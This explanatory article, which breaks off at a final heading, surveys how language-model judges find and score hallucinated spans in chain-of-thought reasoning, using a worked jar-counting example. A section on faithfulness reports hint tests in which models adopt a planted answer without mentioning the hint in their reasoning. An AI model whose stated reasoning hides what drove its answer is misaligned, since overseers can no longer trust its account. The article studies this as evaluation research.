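# Using a Language Model as a Judge to Locate Hallucinated Spans in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

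## What a judge looks for in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a large language model writes before or with its answer to a question. Writing out the steps helps models solve multi-step problems and gives people a text to inspect. That text often contains hallucinations, which are statements that read well but conflict with the material the model had to work from or have no basis in it.

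Checking such text by hand is slow, so researchers often give the work to a second language model, the judge. The judge receives the chain of thought and a prompt that states what to look for and what to treat as correct, called the source of truth. The source of truth can be a reference document, which is a text the reasoning should rest on, such as the question itself, a passage, an article, or the output of a software tool. It can also be a ground-truth answer, which is the known correct final answer without its derivation. A blind judge has neither and must rely on what it learned in training.

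### The jar problem

A shop has 12 crates that hold 8 jars each, and it sells 10 jars each weekday. How many jars remain after Monday to Sunday? The crates hold 96 jars, five weekdays use up 50, and 46 remain. Suppose a model answers 4, with this chain of thought:

| Step | Text | Against the question | Taken on its own | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "12 crates with 6 jars each" | The question gives 8 | Nothing to check | Contradicted |
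| 2 | "12 × 6 = 72" | There are 96 jars | Correct arithmetic | Inherited error |
| 3 | "10 a day for 7 days = 70" | The shop sells on weekdays only | Correct arithmetic | Missing context |
| 4 | "72 − 70 = 4" | 46 jars remain | Wrong: the result is 2 | Calculation error |

Most of these labels come from two judge prompts in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025). A step is contradicted when it conflicts with a statement in the source of truth. Missing context means that the reasoning leaves out a condition that affects the result, here the word "weekday". Step 2 is correct in itself but starts from an earlier wrong value, and people disagree about whether a judge should mark it.

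The errors a judge can catch depend on the information it is given. If it has the question, it can identify the 6, the seven days and the bad subtraction as errors. If it has only the correct answer, 46, it can tell that the chain fails but must still work out where. A judge that sees just the chain has grounds to flag only the subtraction.

### Why a location is worth more than a verdict

A judge that returned only "yes, this contains a hallucination" would be right about the jar chain but wouldn't show where the errors are. Correcting the misread 6 would still leave the error about selling jars on Saturday. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) criticize most earlier work for stopping at a binary verdict, when people who rely on a text often need to know which parts are unsupported. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) lists several well-known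 detectors for reasoning that reduce a whole chain to one confidence value and cannot locate its first error.

A correct final answer does not show that the reasoning is sound. Lee and Hockenmaier's (2025) survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cites a benchmark in which as many as 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems rested on invalid reasoning. The same problem occurs with factual questions. In an example from *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026), a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after reasoning that puts the mountain in Arizona. Atmakuru and Goyal used GPT-4.1-mini to check the chains of six open models and found a false fact in 27% to 55% of sentences, depending on the model and the dataset. Training that rewards only the final answer reinforces those false facts along with the rest of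 the text.

There is also a suspicion that some detectors hardly use the reasoning at all. Zollicoffer and Vu (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, propose two tests for this. One puts the correct final answer into every response and leaves the reasoning untouched; the other deletes the steps that announce an answer. If a detector's performance depends on those edits, it was relying on the answer. A judge that must quote the faulty passage is easier to check, because a reader can look at the passage and see whether anything is wrong with it. (The judge may still have picked the passage by working backwards from a wrong answer.)

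A judge can give the location of a hallucination as a step or a span. A step is one unit of reasoning, usually a sentence, a line or a numbered paragraph. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that the format of a model's training data strongly affects how it lays out its reasoning, so one model's step may contain several of another's. A span is any continuous stretch of characters in the text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) defines it by the position of its first character, the position just after its last, and a category. If the jar chain starts at character 1, the misread line is the span (1, 27, contradicted).

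Some judges only have to name the earliest wrong step, a task called first-error localisation. In the jar chain that is step 1, so the judge doesn't report the seven days or the bad subtraction, although neither has anything to do with the 6. The argument for stopping early is that later steps can become hard to assess. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset of human-labelled reasoning, treats the logical correctness of any step that follows an illogical one as undefined. The dataset still labels chains step by step, since this shows exactly where a chain fails and distinguishes different kinds of error.

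### Supported, true, and following from earlier steps

Calling a step "right" can mean that the source supports it, that it is true, or that it follows from the earlier steps. A judge may be prompted to check for one of these while a reader of its scores assumes it checked for another.

When the source is wrong or silent, a claim can be supported without being true, or true without being supported. Albert Einstein died in 1955. If a passage says 1965, it supports a chain that repeats the error and contradicts one that gives the correct year. If the passage neither states the year nor gives enough information to derive it, both answers are unsupported. In the jar problem, truth is hardly a separate issue because the crates exist only in the question, so a judge for such problems needs the question and some arithmetic. A judge for history or medicine also needs a rule for handling conflicts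 between its own knowledge and the document.

Whether a step follows from earlier steps is a separate question from whether it is supported. Lee and Hockenmaier call support "groundedness" and sound inference "validity", and they also use Einstein to illustrate the difference. The claim that he died in 1965 is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955. It is invalid if earlier steps have already established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. A sentence can be both ungrounded and invalid, and a judge that reports only "error" doesn't show which problem it found.

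Jacovi and colleagues built this separation into their labels. Their annotators marked each step as introducing a fact, drawing an inference, or both. They checked facts against Wikipedia paragraphs, and checked inferences by assuming that every stated fact was correct. In one example, a chain comparing the populations of California and Texas gives Texas 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is false, but the inference still counts as correct, as does "12 × 6 = 72."

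The two checks can give very different impressions of the same text. In the main part of the dataset, annotators accepted 1,063 of 1,250 inference steps, about 85%, yet only 200 of the 1,002 chains were correct throughout. Part of that gap arose because annotators saw at most three paragraphs for each factual step, so they sometimes marked a step "unsupported" when the search had missed the right page. A judge model can likewise mark a true step "unsupported" if the document it was given lacks the evidence.

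The word "hallucination" doesn't specify which check a judge should make. Lee and Hockenmaier found that it usually covers both nonsensical text and text that departs from its source, but that some researchers use it only for text that departs from its source. A judge using the broader definition would flag "72 − 70 = 4" as a hallucination, while one using the narrower definition would consider it just a mistake.

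Not every check needs a language model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends mechanical checks wherever the subject allows them, such as a calculator for sums or a proof checker for formal mathematics. It treats judging against a written rubric as a fallback whose results should get less weight. That seems right for the subtraction in step 4, but a mechanical check helps less with the seven days in step 3, where the arithmetic is correct and the error comes from misreading a sentence.

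### Unfaithful reasoning, and the judge's own

The word "faithful" is more confusing because, as Lee and Hockenmaier note, researchers use it in two ways. Some call reasoning faithful when it agrees with the question and the earlier steps, meaning that it is supported and valid. Others call it faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Unfaithfulness in this second sense is a separate problem from hallucination, and a judge cannot determine whether it has occurred by comparing one text with another.

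A chain of thought can be correct without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. In the jar problem, suppose the prompt accidentally contains the answer 46, and the model copies it and then writes a flawless derivation with 96 jars, 50 sold and 46 left. The judge should mark nothing, even though the chain is unfaithful. Now suppose the model processed the 8 as a 6 and continued from there. That chain is full of errors but may be faithful. Nwadike and colleagues also distinguish faithful from valid reasoning, and they suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes. This test requires access to the model, but a judge has only the text.

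A common test plants a hint in the question, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and its chain never mentions the professor, the test counts the chain as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three small open models for *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and got a rate of at least 80% in every setting. They doubt that the rate reflects only unfaithfulness, because a chain can also leave something out when it summarizes. With 16 attempts at each question, one of the models, gemma-3-4b-it, had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. Extra attempts changed little for hints in the form of hidden metadata or marks beside the options, which looks more like real unfaithfulness. The test also uses a judge, gpt-oss-20b, which agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time. This judge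 only decides whether the chain mentions the hint and does not look for false statements.

Many judges also write a chain of thought before they list any spans, and this reasoning can contain hallucinations too. It is unclear whether it helps. Su and colleagues asked two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, to find unsupported spans with and without reasoning first. On a single attempt, reasoning did not improve Qwen2.5-7B's results and slightly improved Qwen3-8B's. The gains were larger when the researchers took several attempts and kept the one that best matched the human labels, but that is only possible in a test, where the labels are known. The usual scores don't measure the quality of the judge's reasoning, so a judge gets full credit for marking "6 jars each" even if it did so because it misread the question in some other way.

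### Scoring a marked span

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its spans with those of a human annotator, character by character. Let J be the set of character positions that the judge marks and H the set that the human marks. Semin and colleagues use three measures:

- Precision = |J ∩ H| / |J|, the share of the judge's marking that the human also marked.
- Recall = |J ∩ H| / |H|, the share of the human's marking that the judge found.
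- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are.

A fourth measure, intersection-over-union, is |J ∩ H| / |J ∪ H|: the characters that both marked, divided by the characters that either marked.

Suppose the human marks "12 crates with 6 jars each", which is 26 characters with spaces, and the judge marks "6 jars each", which is 11. All 11 are inside the human's span, so precision is 11/11 = 1 and recall is 11/26 = 0.42. F1 is 0.59 and intersection-over-union is 0.42. These scores are modest, even though the judge found the error and marked it more tightly than the human did. If the judge had marked only the character "6", arguably the most exact choice, F1 would have dropped to 0.07. Step-level scoring counts all of these markings as a hit on step 1.

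A low span score can mean that the judge missed the error or that it cut the text differently, so it helps to see precision and recall separately. F1 and intersection-over-union do not distinguish over-marking from under-marking, since both stay the same when the judge's and the human's spans are swapped. For the same pair of markings, F1 is also higher than intersection-over-union unless the overlap is perfect or absent, which makes scores hard to compare across papers that use different measures. For scale, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, report that the best entries in a contest on marking hallucinations in image descriptions averaged an intersection-over-union of 0.51.

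Two scoring conventions can change these numbers considerably. The first is whether labels count. Semin and colleagues report a "hard" score, which counts an overlap only if the labels also match, and a "soft" score, which ignores labels. The second is how to score texts with no errors, where the formulas divide zero by zero. When Su and colleagues train a judge, they give it the maximum score if neither it nor the human marked anything. Under a rule like that, a test set with many clean texts inflates the score of a judge that seldom marks anything.

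For labels on whole steps, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Human annotators often score noticeably below 1. Jacovi and colleagues had five people label each chain and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that allows for more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.49 for factual support and 0.46 for logic. 18% of the chains had at least one step on which no three annotators chose the same label. The researchers moved those chains into a separate set, so scores on the main set reflect a judge's performance on the clearer cases.

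## How published judge prompts are written

A prompted judge is usually a general-purpose language model with a page of instructions, so the instructions define what counts as an error. Nguyen and colleagues print two of the most detailed examples in a paper that is mainly about a prompting method, in which a model tags the key facts in a question and refers back to them in its answer. Both judges look for hallucinated spans in the chain of thought. The context judge compares the chain of thought with the question. The maths judge checks arithmetic and logic, and is given the correct answer.

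### The context judge

The prompt describes the model as an expert fact-checker and defines the question and any attached passage as "the ONLY source of truth". The judge looks for contradictions, such as John having three apples in the chain but five in the question, and for missing context, such as a chain that does not account for the condition "only on weekdays".

The judge must also not mark three things, the first of which is final answers and conclusions. A wrong final answer usually results from an earlier mistake, so marking both would count that mistake twice. It would also make the number of hallucinations depend on the number of wrong answers, and a judge could find many of these hallucinations by solving the problem itself without reading the steps.

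Restatements of the question are exempt too. Chains of thought often begin by rewording the question, and an overly literal judge might flag "every crate contains eight jars" because the original wording was "hold 8 jars each".

The last exemption is for general world knowledge, unless it contradicts the question. If the question were the only source of truth, the judge would have to flag the claim that a week has five weekdays, which the jar problem never states but every correct solution needs. The "unless" clause covers questions that depart from reality. For example, if a puzzle sets the week at ten days, a chain that uses seven is wrong.

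Under these rules, the context judge has no label for a claim that is merely unsupported. Suppose the jar chain claimed that two jars had broken. The question doesn't rule that out, so the claim is not a contradiction. The chain has not ignored anything, so the claim is not missing context either. The maths judge might label it as faulty logic.

For each finding, the judge must copy two passages exactly, one from the chain and one from the question. A program can then search the chain for the first passage and highlight it. The second passage serves as evidence, so a reader who sees "6 jars each" next to "8 jars each" can check the finding without rereading the problem.

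### The maths judge and the ground-truth rule

The maths judge receives the question, the chain and the correct final answer. It reports calculation errors, where the arithmetic is wrong ("5 * 4 = 25"), and logical errors, where a step is flawed or misreads the problem. The prompt's examples of logical errors include adding when the problem calls for subtraction and confusing "days after" with "days before". For a logical error, the judge must give a span from the chain and another from the misread part of the question. For a calculation error, the question span is null because the arithmetic is wrong regardless of the question.

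The judge must not flag correct arithmetic on values that came from an earlier error. The prompt's example is 53 + 70 + 99 = 222, which is correct even if the 53 should have been something else. This rule settles the dispute over inherited errors by marking a mistake only where it enters the chain. Without it, one misread number near the start could lead the judge to mark most of the later lines as errors, and long chains would look much worse than short ones with the same mistake. But the marks don't show how far the error spread. The jar chain's "12 × 6 = 72" stays unmarked, although 72 is the wrong number of jars.

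This judge also may not flag the format of the final answer. The exemption is narrower than the context judge's, which covers the answer's content.

The ground-truth rule covers how the judge should use the correct answer. If the model's answer matches it, the judge should "be VERY skeptical about flagging errors", since an apparent error "likely means you misidentified an error", and should double-check before reporting one. If the answers differ, "there MUST be at least one error", and the judge has to find where the reasoning went wrong. The judge should use the correct answer to validate its analysis, not to replace it.

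The instruction to find an error whenever the final answer is wrong is logically sound, with two exceptions, because correct reasoning from a correct reading of the question cannot end in a wrong answer. The exceptions are questions with more than one fair reading and benchmarks with a wrong answer key, where the instruction pushes the judge to report an error that isn't there.

The instruction for correct answers is only a rule of thumb, because mistakes can cancel out. A chain that runs "12 × 8 = 98" and then "98 − 50 = 46" reaches the correct answer, 46, through two false calculations. A careful judge would still flag both, but the prompt discourages this.

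### Both judges on the jar problem

The faulty jar chain reads "12 crates with 6 jars each", "12 × 6 = 72", "10 a day for 7 days = 70" and "72 − 70 = 4". A context judge that followed its instructions would return something like this:

```json
{
  "has_hallucinations": true,
  "hallucination_count": 2,
  "hallucinations": [
    {
      "type": "contradiction",
      "explanation": "Each crate holds 8 jars, not 6.",
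      "answer_span": "12 crates with 6 jars each",
      "question_span": "12 crates that hold 8 jars each"
    },
    {
      "type": "missing_context",
      "explanation": "The shop sells on weekdays only, so 5 days count.",
      "answer_span": "10 a day for 7 days = 70",
      "question_span": "10 jars each weekday"
    }
  ]
}
```

It passes over "12 × 6 = 72" because the question never states the total. It also passes over the last line, which is the conclusion. The maths judge, which knows that the answer is 46, should return this:

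```json
{
  "has_errors": true,
  "error_count": 2,
  "errors": [
    {
      "type": "logical_error",
      "explanation": "The week has 5 selling days, so 50 jars are sold.",
      "answer_span": "10 a day for 7 days = 70",
      "question_span": "10 jars each weekday"
    },
    {
      "type": "calculation_error",
      "explanation": "72 − 70 is 2, not 4.",
      "answer_span": "72 − 70 = 4",
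      "question_span": null
    }
  ]
}
```

The subtraction is a clear case, but the seven days take some interpretation. 10 × 7 is 70, but the 7 first appears in this step, where it comes from misreading the problem, and the definition of a logical error includes misreading the problem. Both judges therefore report the same line under different names, so adding their counts gives four errors in a chain that has three. The misread 6 arguably counts as a logical error too, although the prompt's examples involve wrong operations, formulas and dates, not miscopied numbers.

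The prompt could make more use of the correct answer. It requires the judge to find at least one error, so the judge could stop after finding the bad subtraction. But fixing the subtraction gives 2, and fixing the number of days as well gives 72 − 50 = 22. The chain reaches the correct answer, 46, only when the 6 is also changed to an 8. A prompt could ask the judge to fix every error it marks and check that the corrected chain gives the right answer. Here, that check would show the judge that it had missed the third error.

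Both formats also put the verdict and the error count before the findings. A language model generates its output in order, so unless it reasons first, it gives the count before it has listed any errors. Counting the listed errors is therefore safer than using the model's count.

### When a final answer contradicts the question

One of the paper's examples breaks the context judge's rule on final answers. The puzzle is to rank seven vehicles by age, given that the bus is the second-newest. The chain ends its ranking with the motorcycle, the truck and the bus, and concludes that the bus is the newest. The paper labels this conclusion a contradiction of a stated fact.

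The context judge's instructions forbid that label, whether a person or a judge wrote it. Still, the label is hard to call wrong, because the conclusion does conflict with a specific fact in the question, and both conflicting passages can be quoted. The prompt includes instructions to flag contradictions and to leave conclusions unmarked, but no rule for which takes priority. In this case, a judge could have followed both by marking the ordering, which already puts the bus in the newest position.

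In another example, the only error is in text that the context judge is not allowed to mark. A puzzle asks whether a yellow circle, a black triangle or both are to the left of a small black square. The chain correctly works out that both are, then picks the option that names only the triangle. The paper describes the hallucination as a failure to include the circle, but the only faulty text is the letter of the chosen option.

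### Omissions

When a chain leaves something out, any judge that has to report spans has trouble marking the error. The jar chain is an easy case, because the ignored word "weekday" has an obvious counterpart in "7 days". Nguyen and colleagues instruct the judge to mark the place where the missing context should have been used, which works if the chain has one such place.

The location of the error is less clear in their example about a man named Thomas, who withdraws $1,000 in twenties, loses ten bills on the way home and then spends half of the rest. The chain halves all fifty bills and subtracts the lost ten only at the end, after the money has been converted to five-dollar bills. It should have subtracted them before halving, but the visible error is the last subtraction. Two judges could mark different lines, each with a good reason, and a character-by-character comparison would find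 no overlap.

Sometimes the error is an omission, and the chain has no wrong span to mark. If the jar question had also asked how many crates were empty and the chain never mentioned it, every character of the chain could be correct, and the only relevant passage would be the unanswered request in the question. This is another reason to require a question span, which identifies what is missing even when the choice of answer span is arbitrary.

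*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) labels omissions without locating them. Its dataset covers the answers that models write after calling a software tool, such as a weather service or a database, so the judge reads replies to users, not chains of thought. For an omission, the judge labels the whole reply and returns an empty list of spans. This avoids choosing an arbitrary location, but a clean reply also gets an empty list, so a score based on spans alone cannot distinguish the two, and the label needs to be scored separately.

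Omissions made up 32.7% of the 2,155 naturally occurring responses that Ivanov and colleagues counted as hallucinated, more than any other type. They may be harder to locate than to detect. On the dataset's test set, which consists largely of artificially altered examples, GPT-4o with no worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 57 out of 100 for recognising responses with omissions and 55 for responses with contradicted values. Kimi 2.6 had 58 and 56. GPT-5.4-mini did much worse on omissions, scoring 38 compared with 55 on contradicted values.

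### Two judges and an arbiter

The 32.7% figure comes from annotation by several judges. Four small open models wrote answers to 2,500 tool-use dialogues, which left 9,163 usable responses. DeepSeek-v4-Flash and GLM-4.7 then judged each response independently with the same prompt. Each received the user's query, the tool's output and the response, and returned a yes-or-no verdict, a main error type and a list of exact quotations, each with an error type and a short explanation.

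GPT-4o acted as arbiter, using the same prompt as the two judges. It reviewed every response that both had called hallucinated and a random 15% of those on which they disagreed. It could therefore overturn false alarms the judges shared, but it did not review the errors that both had missed. It also could not correct a fault in the prompt, because it was following the same instructions.

Ivanov and colleagues define an omission as leaving out information that the query required, but under their judges' prompt, any response that "omits information from the tool output" counts. Almost any concise answer does that. For example, someone who asks for the temperature doesn't need the weather station's coordinates. Ivanov and colleagues make this distinction in a separate prompt for creating artificial omissions. If the judges applied their prompt literally, the share of omissions is too high.

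Truncation could also have led the judges to report errors that weren't there. They saw at most 2,500 characters of the response, so they might have counted information that came later as missing. The same limit applied to the tool output, so they might have treated a claim as invented when the text supporting it had been cut.

The paper defines the category "missing tool" in three different ways. Its main definition covers responses that claim or offer an action no available tool can perform, such as booking a table. The judges' prompt defines it as factual content with no basis in the tool's response, which is hard to separate from "overgeneration", the label for unsupported elaboration. The judges could not have applied the main definition because they did not see the list of available tools. Another prompt, used to test models on the finished dataset, counts both invented facts and unsolicited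 offers of help as "missing tool". An invented date is therefore "overgeneration" under the main definition but "missing tool" under both prompts.

That testing prompt, unlike the context judge's, requires the judge to mark only the wrong value, such as "Miami" rather than "the team is Miami". The judge must also give the value's text and its start and end positions. Under this rule, the judge would mark only the character "6" for the first error in the jar chain, whereas the context judge may quote the whole line.

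A minimal span isn't always available. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) trains a hallucination detector with span labels from RAGTruth, a dataset of texts that models wrote from supplied material, and extends the labels to three more models. In an example from the paper, a model describing a restaurant from a data record wrote that it was open "Monday through Sunday from 17:00 to 22:00". The record shows it closed on Mondays and closing at 21:00 on four of the other six days. RAGTruth marks the claim about opening hours as a hallucinated span, including the word "Sunday", although the restaurant does open on Sundays. The error is in the range as a whole, so cutting the span down to "Monday" and "22:00" would lose part of it.

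### Labels for every sentence, or just a list of quotations

Atmakuru and Goyal prompt their judge to label every sentence of a model's reasoning. The judge receives an article, a question about it, and the model's reasoning and answer. It splits the reasoning into sentences and returns each one word for word with a code: 0 for hallucinated, 1 for not hallucinated and 2 for no factual information. Code 2 is useful because chains of thought contain many remarks like "Let me think", which are neither true nor false.

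Labeling every sentence produces a longer output than listing only the errors, but it shows which sentences the judge accepted and which it skipped. The output is a JSON object with the sentences as keys, and keys are supposed to be unique, so a sentence that appears twice in the reasoning may get only one label.

The prompt has no rule about inherited errors. In the jar chain, "12 crates with 6 jars each" clearly gets a 0, but "12 × 6 = 72" could get a 0 because the source implies 96 jars, or a 1 because the multiplication is right. The prompt also gives contradicted and unsupported claims the same code, because it defines a hallucination as any fact that the article does not support.

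The source of truth also changes with the dataset. Trivia questions have no accompanying article, and Atmakuru and Goyal used the same prompt for them without a web search because searching for every sentence would have cost too much. The judge had to rely mainly on its own knowledge. It is unclear which model was used, because the judge is GPT-4.1-mini in the paper's main text but GPT-5.1-mini in this prompt's caption.

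Another part of the study tracks individual false claims, which required different prompts. In the first, the judge must list three hallucinated facts from each trivia chain, rewritten as complete sentences with names in place of pronouns. This gives the judge a reason to supply three even when the chain contains fewer, so a second prompt requires a web search for each claim and counts anything vague, partly true or unverifiable as true. Rewriting a claim makes it easier to search for, but the new sentence may not appear in the chain, in which case the claim's location is lost.

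Another of their prompts separates claims the model later retracts from claims it keeps. Reasoning models often retract claims, and neither judge in the jar example has a rule for this. A context judge could mark "6 jars each" even if the next line were "No, wait, 8".

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) uses the simplest design. GLM-5.1 compares a short answer with reference evidence and returns a label and a list of exact quotations. The label is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for grounded, the reverse of Atmakuru and Goyal's codes, so one set must be flipped before the two are pooled. A program then marks as hallucinated every token (a word or piece of a word) that overlaps a quotation, and these token labels are used to train a detector that reads the model's internal signals. The labels have no error categories, so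 they don't distinguish an invented date from a miscopied one. If the judge quotes a whole sentence to report one wrong name, the training data labels every word in that sentence as hallucinated.

| Judge | Source of truth | Unit | Categories | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, context | Question and any attached passage | Quotations from chain and question | Contradiction, missing context | Final answers, paraphrases, world knowledge that does not contradict the question |
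| Nguyen and colleagues, maths | Question and ground-truth answer | Quotation from chain, plus one from the question for logical errors | Calculation error, logical error | Correct arithmetic on inherited values, format of the final answer |
| Atmakuru and Goyal, every sentence | Article, or mainly the judge's own knowledge for trivia | Sentence | Hallucinated, not hallucinated, no factual information | None, though code 2 sets aside sentences without facts |
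| Ivanov and colleagues, annotation | Tool output, up to 2,500 characters | Quotation, or whole response for omissions | Answer mismatch, missing tool, overgeneration, undergeneration (omission), clean | None |
| Ivanov and colleagues, testing | Tool output within the full dialogue | Character positions and quotation, or whole response for omissions | The same five, with "missing tool" redefined | Words around a wrong value |
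| Fonseca and colleagues | Reference evidence | Quotation, converted to tokens | Hallucinated, grounded | None in the method description |

The exclusions column matters most in practice. Even when the chain and judge model stay the same, adding or removing the rule on inherited errors can change the number of marked lines several-fold, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

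### Requests and results

A published prompt records what the researchers asked for, but it is not evidence that the judge complied. A program can check some of the output by confirming that every quotation occurs in the chain, that calculation errors have a null question span, and that the count matches the list. It can also flag any span in the final answer, which would have caught the label on the bus.

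Researchers can't tell from the output alone whether a judge followed other instructions. A maths judge that reports no errors in a chain with the correct answer may have checked every calculation or only seen that the answers matched. A context judge that accepts a true statement may have found it in the question or remembered it from training. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the judge's input, for instance by putting a false statement in the source or replacing the correct answer with a wrong one, and observe whether the labels change.

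## Experiments on the format in which spans are reported

A judge that finds an error must also report its location. Encoder models such as BERT, an older design, output one label for each input token, so every label has a position. A generative language model writes new text that has no built-in link to positions in its input. The judge therefore has to describe the location in words, numbers or markup, and a program has to convert that description into character positions.

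### Tagging, indexing and matching

In January 2026, Semin and colleagues sorted the methods that researchers had tried into three strategies. Here is how a judge could report the span "6 jars each" from the faulty jar chain under each of them:

| Strategy | What the judge writes |
|---|---|
| Tagging | `12 crates with <error type="contradicted">6 jars each</error>`, then the other three lines of the chain |
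| Indexing | `[15:26] = contradicted` |
| Matching | `[{"text": "6 jars each", "label": "contradicted"}]` |

The indices here count characters from 0. Matching is the strategy behind the judge prompts that ask for exact quotations.

All three strategies require skills that language models have only imperfectly. Tagging and matching require the judge to copy text exactly, and indexing requires it to count characters, which it cannot access directly because its input is tokens. Matching also fails to identify a span whose text occurs more than once. If the judge quotes only "6", a search finds it in both "6 jars each" and "12 × 6 = 72". Chains of thought often repeat values this way because each result becomes the input of a later step. In the jar chain, 72 and 70 also appear twice.

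Two of these problems have fixes. A matching judge can add an occurrence number, here 1 for the first "6". For indexing, a program can write each word's position into the input, so that the judge reads `0::12 3::crates 10::with 15::6 17::jars 22::each` and only has to copy a number. Numbering whole steps works the same way but is coarser.

### Results on four tasks

Semin and colleagues compared the strategies on finding the names of people, places and organizations, errors in essays by learners of English, and errors in machine translations. They also used a synthetic task of finding a pattern in about 100 random words, where the same string recurs and only some occurrences count. None of the tasks used reasoning traces, and average input lengths ranged from 112 to 867 characters, far shorter than the traces of current reasoning models.

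The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B with reasoning switched off, using five random seeds for each setting. They also tested GPT-5-mini. These are the hard F1 scores, which require matching labels, for the smallest open model and for GPT-5-mini, out of 100:

| Format | Names | Learner errors | Translation errors | Pattern lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 73.3 / 74.3 | 27.2 / 37.4 | 10.2 / 12.2 | 40.2 / 73.0 |
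| Indexing | 19.1 / 38.3 | 10.4 / 7.7 | 7.5 / 8.0 | 34.1 / 48.8 |
| Indexing, numbered input | 33.7 / 78.9 | 11.0 / 27.1 | 7.5 / 11.3 | 45.4 / 83.2 |
| Matching | 74.1 / 79.0 | 12.1 / 22.4 | 11.4 / 12.1 | 42.8 / 48.4 |
| Matching, occurrence number | 73.0 / 79.5 | 15.4 / 26.7 | 11.9 / 12.3 | 70.1 / 76.4 |

*Each cell gives Qwen3-8B first and GPT-5-mini second.*

Tagging was the most consistent strategy, and it came first with every model on the learner essays. Some errors in those essays are missing words, which an empty pair of tags can mark. Matching relies on quotations, which cannot be empty, so the model was instructed to quote the token just before the gap instead. A judge of reasoning has the same difficulty with omissions, and an empty pair of tags would at least let it mark where a chain skipped a condition.

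Reporting spans as bare indices worked poorly everywhere. Semin and colleagues report that numbering the input raised scores on names by 24 to 52 points, though their table shows a gain of only about 15 for Qwen3-8B. Including the occurrence number made little difference where spans were mostly unique, but it raised scores on pattern lookup by about 30 to 50 points. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, went from 48.5 to 86.5.

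Forcing the output to follow a JSON schema made it easier to parse but sometimes lowered the score. GPT-5-mini's matching score on pattern lookup dropped from 48.4 to 43.5, although with an occurrence number it rose from 76.4 to 85.6. Semin and colleagues suggest that unconstrained models sometimes reason briefly before they answer, and a strict schema prevents this. Models with a separate reasoning phase avoid the problem.

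Translation-error detection is the closest of the four tasks to judging a chain of thought, because the model has to compare two texts and mark where they disagree. Every format scored low on it. The best score was 14.2, from Gemma-4-31B with tagging. The same model and format scored 88.9 on names, so Gemma could report a span once it had found one. Part of the low score comes from having to label each error as minor or major, but without that requirement the score was still only 32.5. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's tagging score on pattern lookup from 40.2 to 89.4 but didn't help on translation errors, where its score went from 10.2 to 9.8.

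### Constraining what the judge can write

Semin and colleagues also built LogitMatch, which makes it impossible for a matching judge to quote text that isn't there. A language model generates each token by scoring its whole vocabulary, and LogitMatch rules out some of the options before the model picks one. On the jar chain it would work like this:

1. The judge writes its JSON answer freely until it opens the quotation marks of the "text" field.
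2. For the next token, LogitMatch allows only tokens that occur in the chain. The judge can start with "6" or "12", but not with "8", which the chain never contains.
3. Once the judge has picked the "6" in the first line, it can either continue with what follows there, " jars", or close the quotation.
4. This repeats until the judge closes the quotation, and then it writes freely again.

A model may split a word into different tokens when it writes than when it reads, so LogitMatch has to accept any token that matches the beginning of the remaining text.

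On learner essays, LogitMatch raised Qwen3-8B's matching score from 12.1 to 17.4. On names, Qwen3-8B lost about a point, while Gemma-4-31B, using occurrence numbers, gained nearly two. The method doesn't determine which of several identical strings the judge is marking. It also needs access to the model's token scores, so Semin and colleagues could not use it with GPT-5-mini.

Earlier researchers tried to constrain how a model tags spans but gave up because of trouble with tokens at the edges of tags. Štulc and Drchal (2026) got it to work in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*. At every point their program lets the model either copy the next piece of the input or write part of a valid tag, and the model cannot stop until it has copied everything. They tested six open models on six datasets. Without the constraint, 34.6% of the tagged copies differed from the input. When models instead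 quoted each span with a few words of context, 8.5% of those contexts did not occur in the input, and the rate rose to 22.4% on long legal passages. With the constraint, only 56 of 255,312 outputs failed, all because the model ran out of tokens or never finished its reasoning.

Constrained tagging, which locates every reported span exactly, barely changed the score on translation errors. Gemma-4-31B scored 13.9 without the constraint and 14.0 with it. This is the clearest evidence that the difficulty of finding errors limits performance more than the difficulty of reporting where they are. On four of the six datasets, quoting with context was more accurate than constrained tagging. A model that tags must copy the whole text and decide at each possible error whether to open a tag, and it opened too many. Constrained tagging missed the fewest true spans of any method but marked more text that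 had no error. That may suit a judge whose marks a person will review, but it would inflate an estimate of the hallucination rate.

A lenient parser may work about as well as the constraint. Štulc and Drchal gave no credit when the model altered the text it was copying, whereas Semin and colleagues searched for the tagged text near its expected position. On learner essays, Gemma-4-31B's tagging scored 36.3 under the strict rule, 50.7 with the constraint and 52.9 with the lenient parser. The comparison is rough because the prompts also differed. The parser has the advantage of working with any model.

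When Štulc and Drchal joined 64 sentences into one text to imitate a long document, most models proposed fewer spans and missed more. On one dataset of names, the constrained score of their smallest model, gemma-4-E2B, fell from 56.4 to 8.5.

### When the judge corrects the error it should quote

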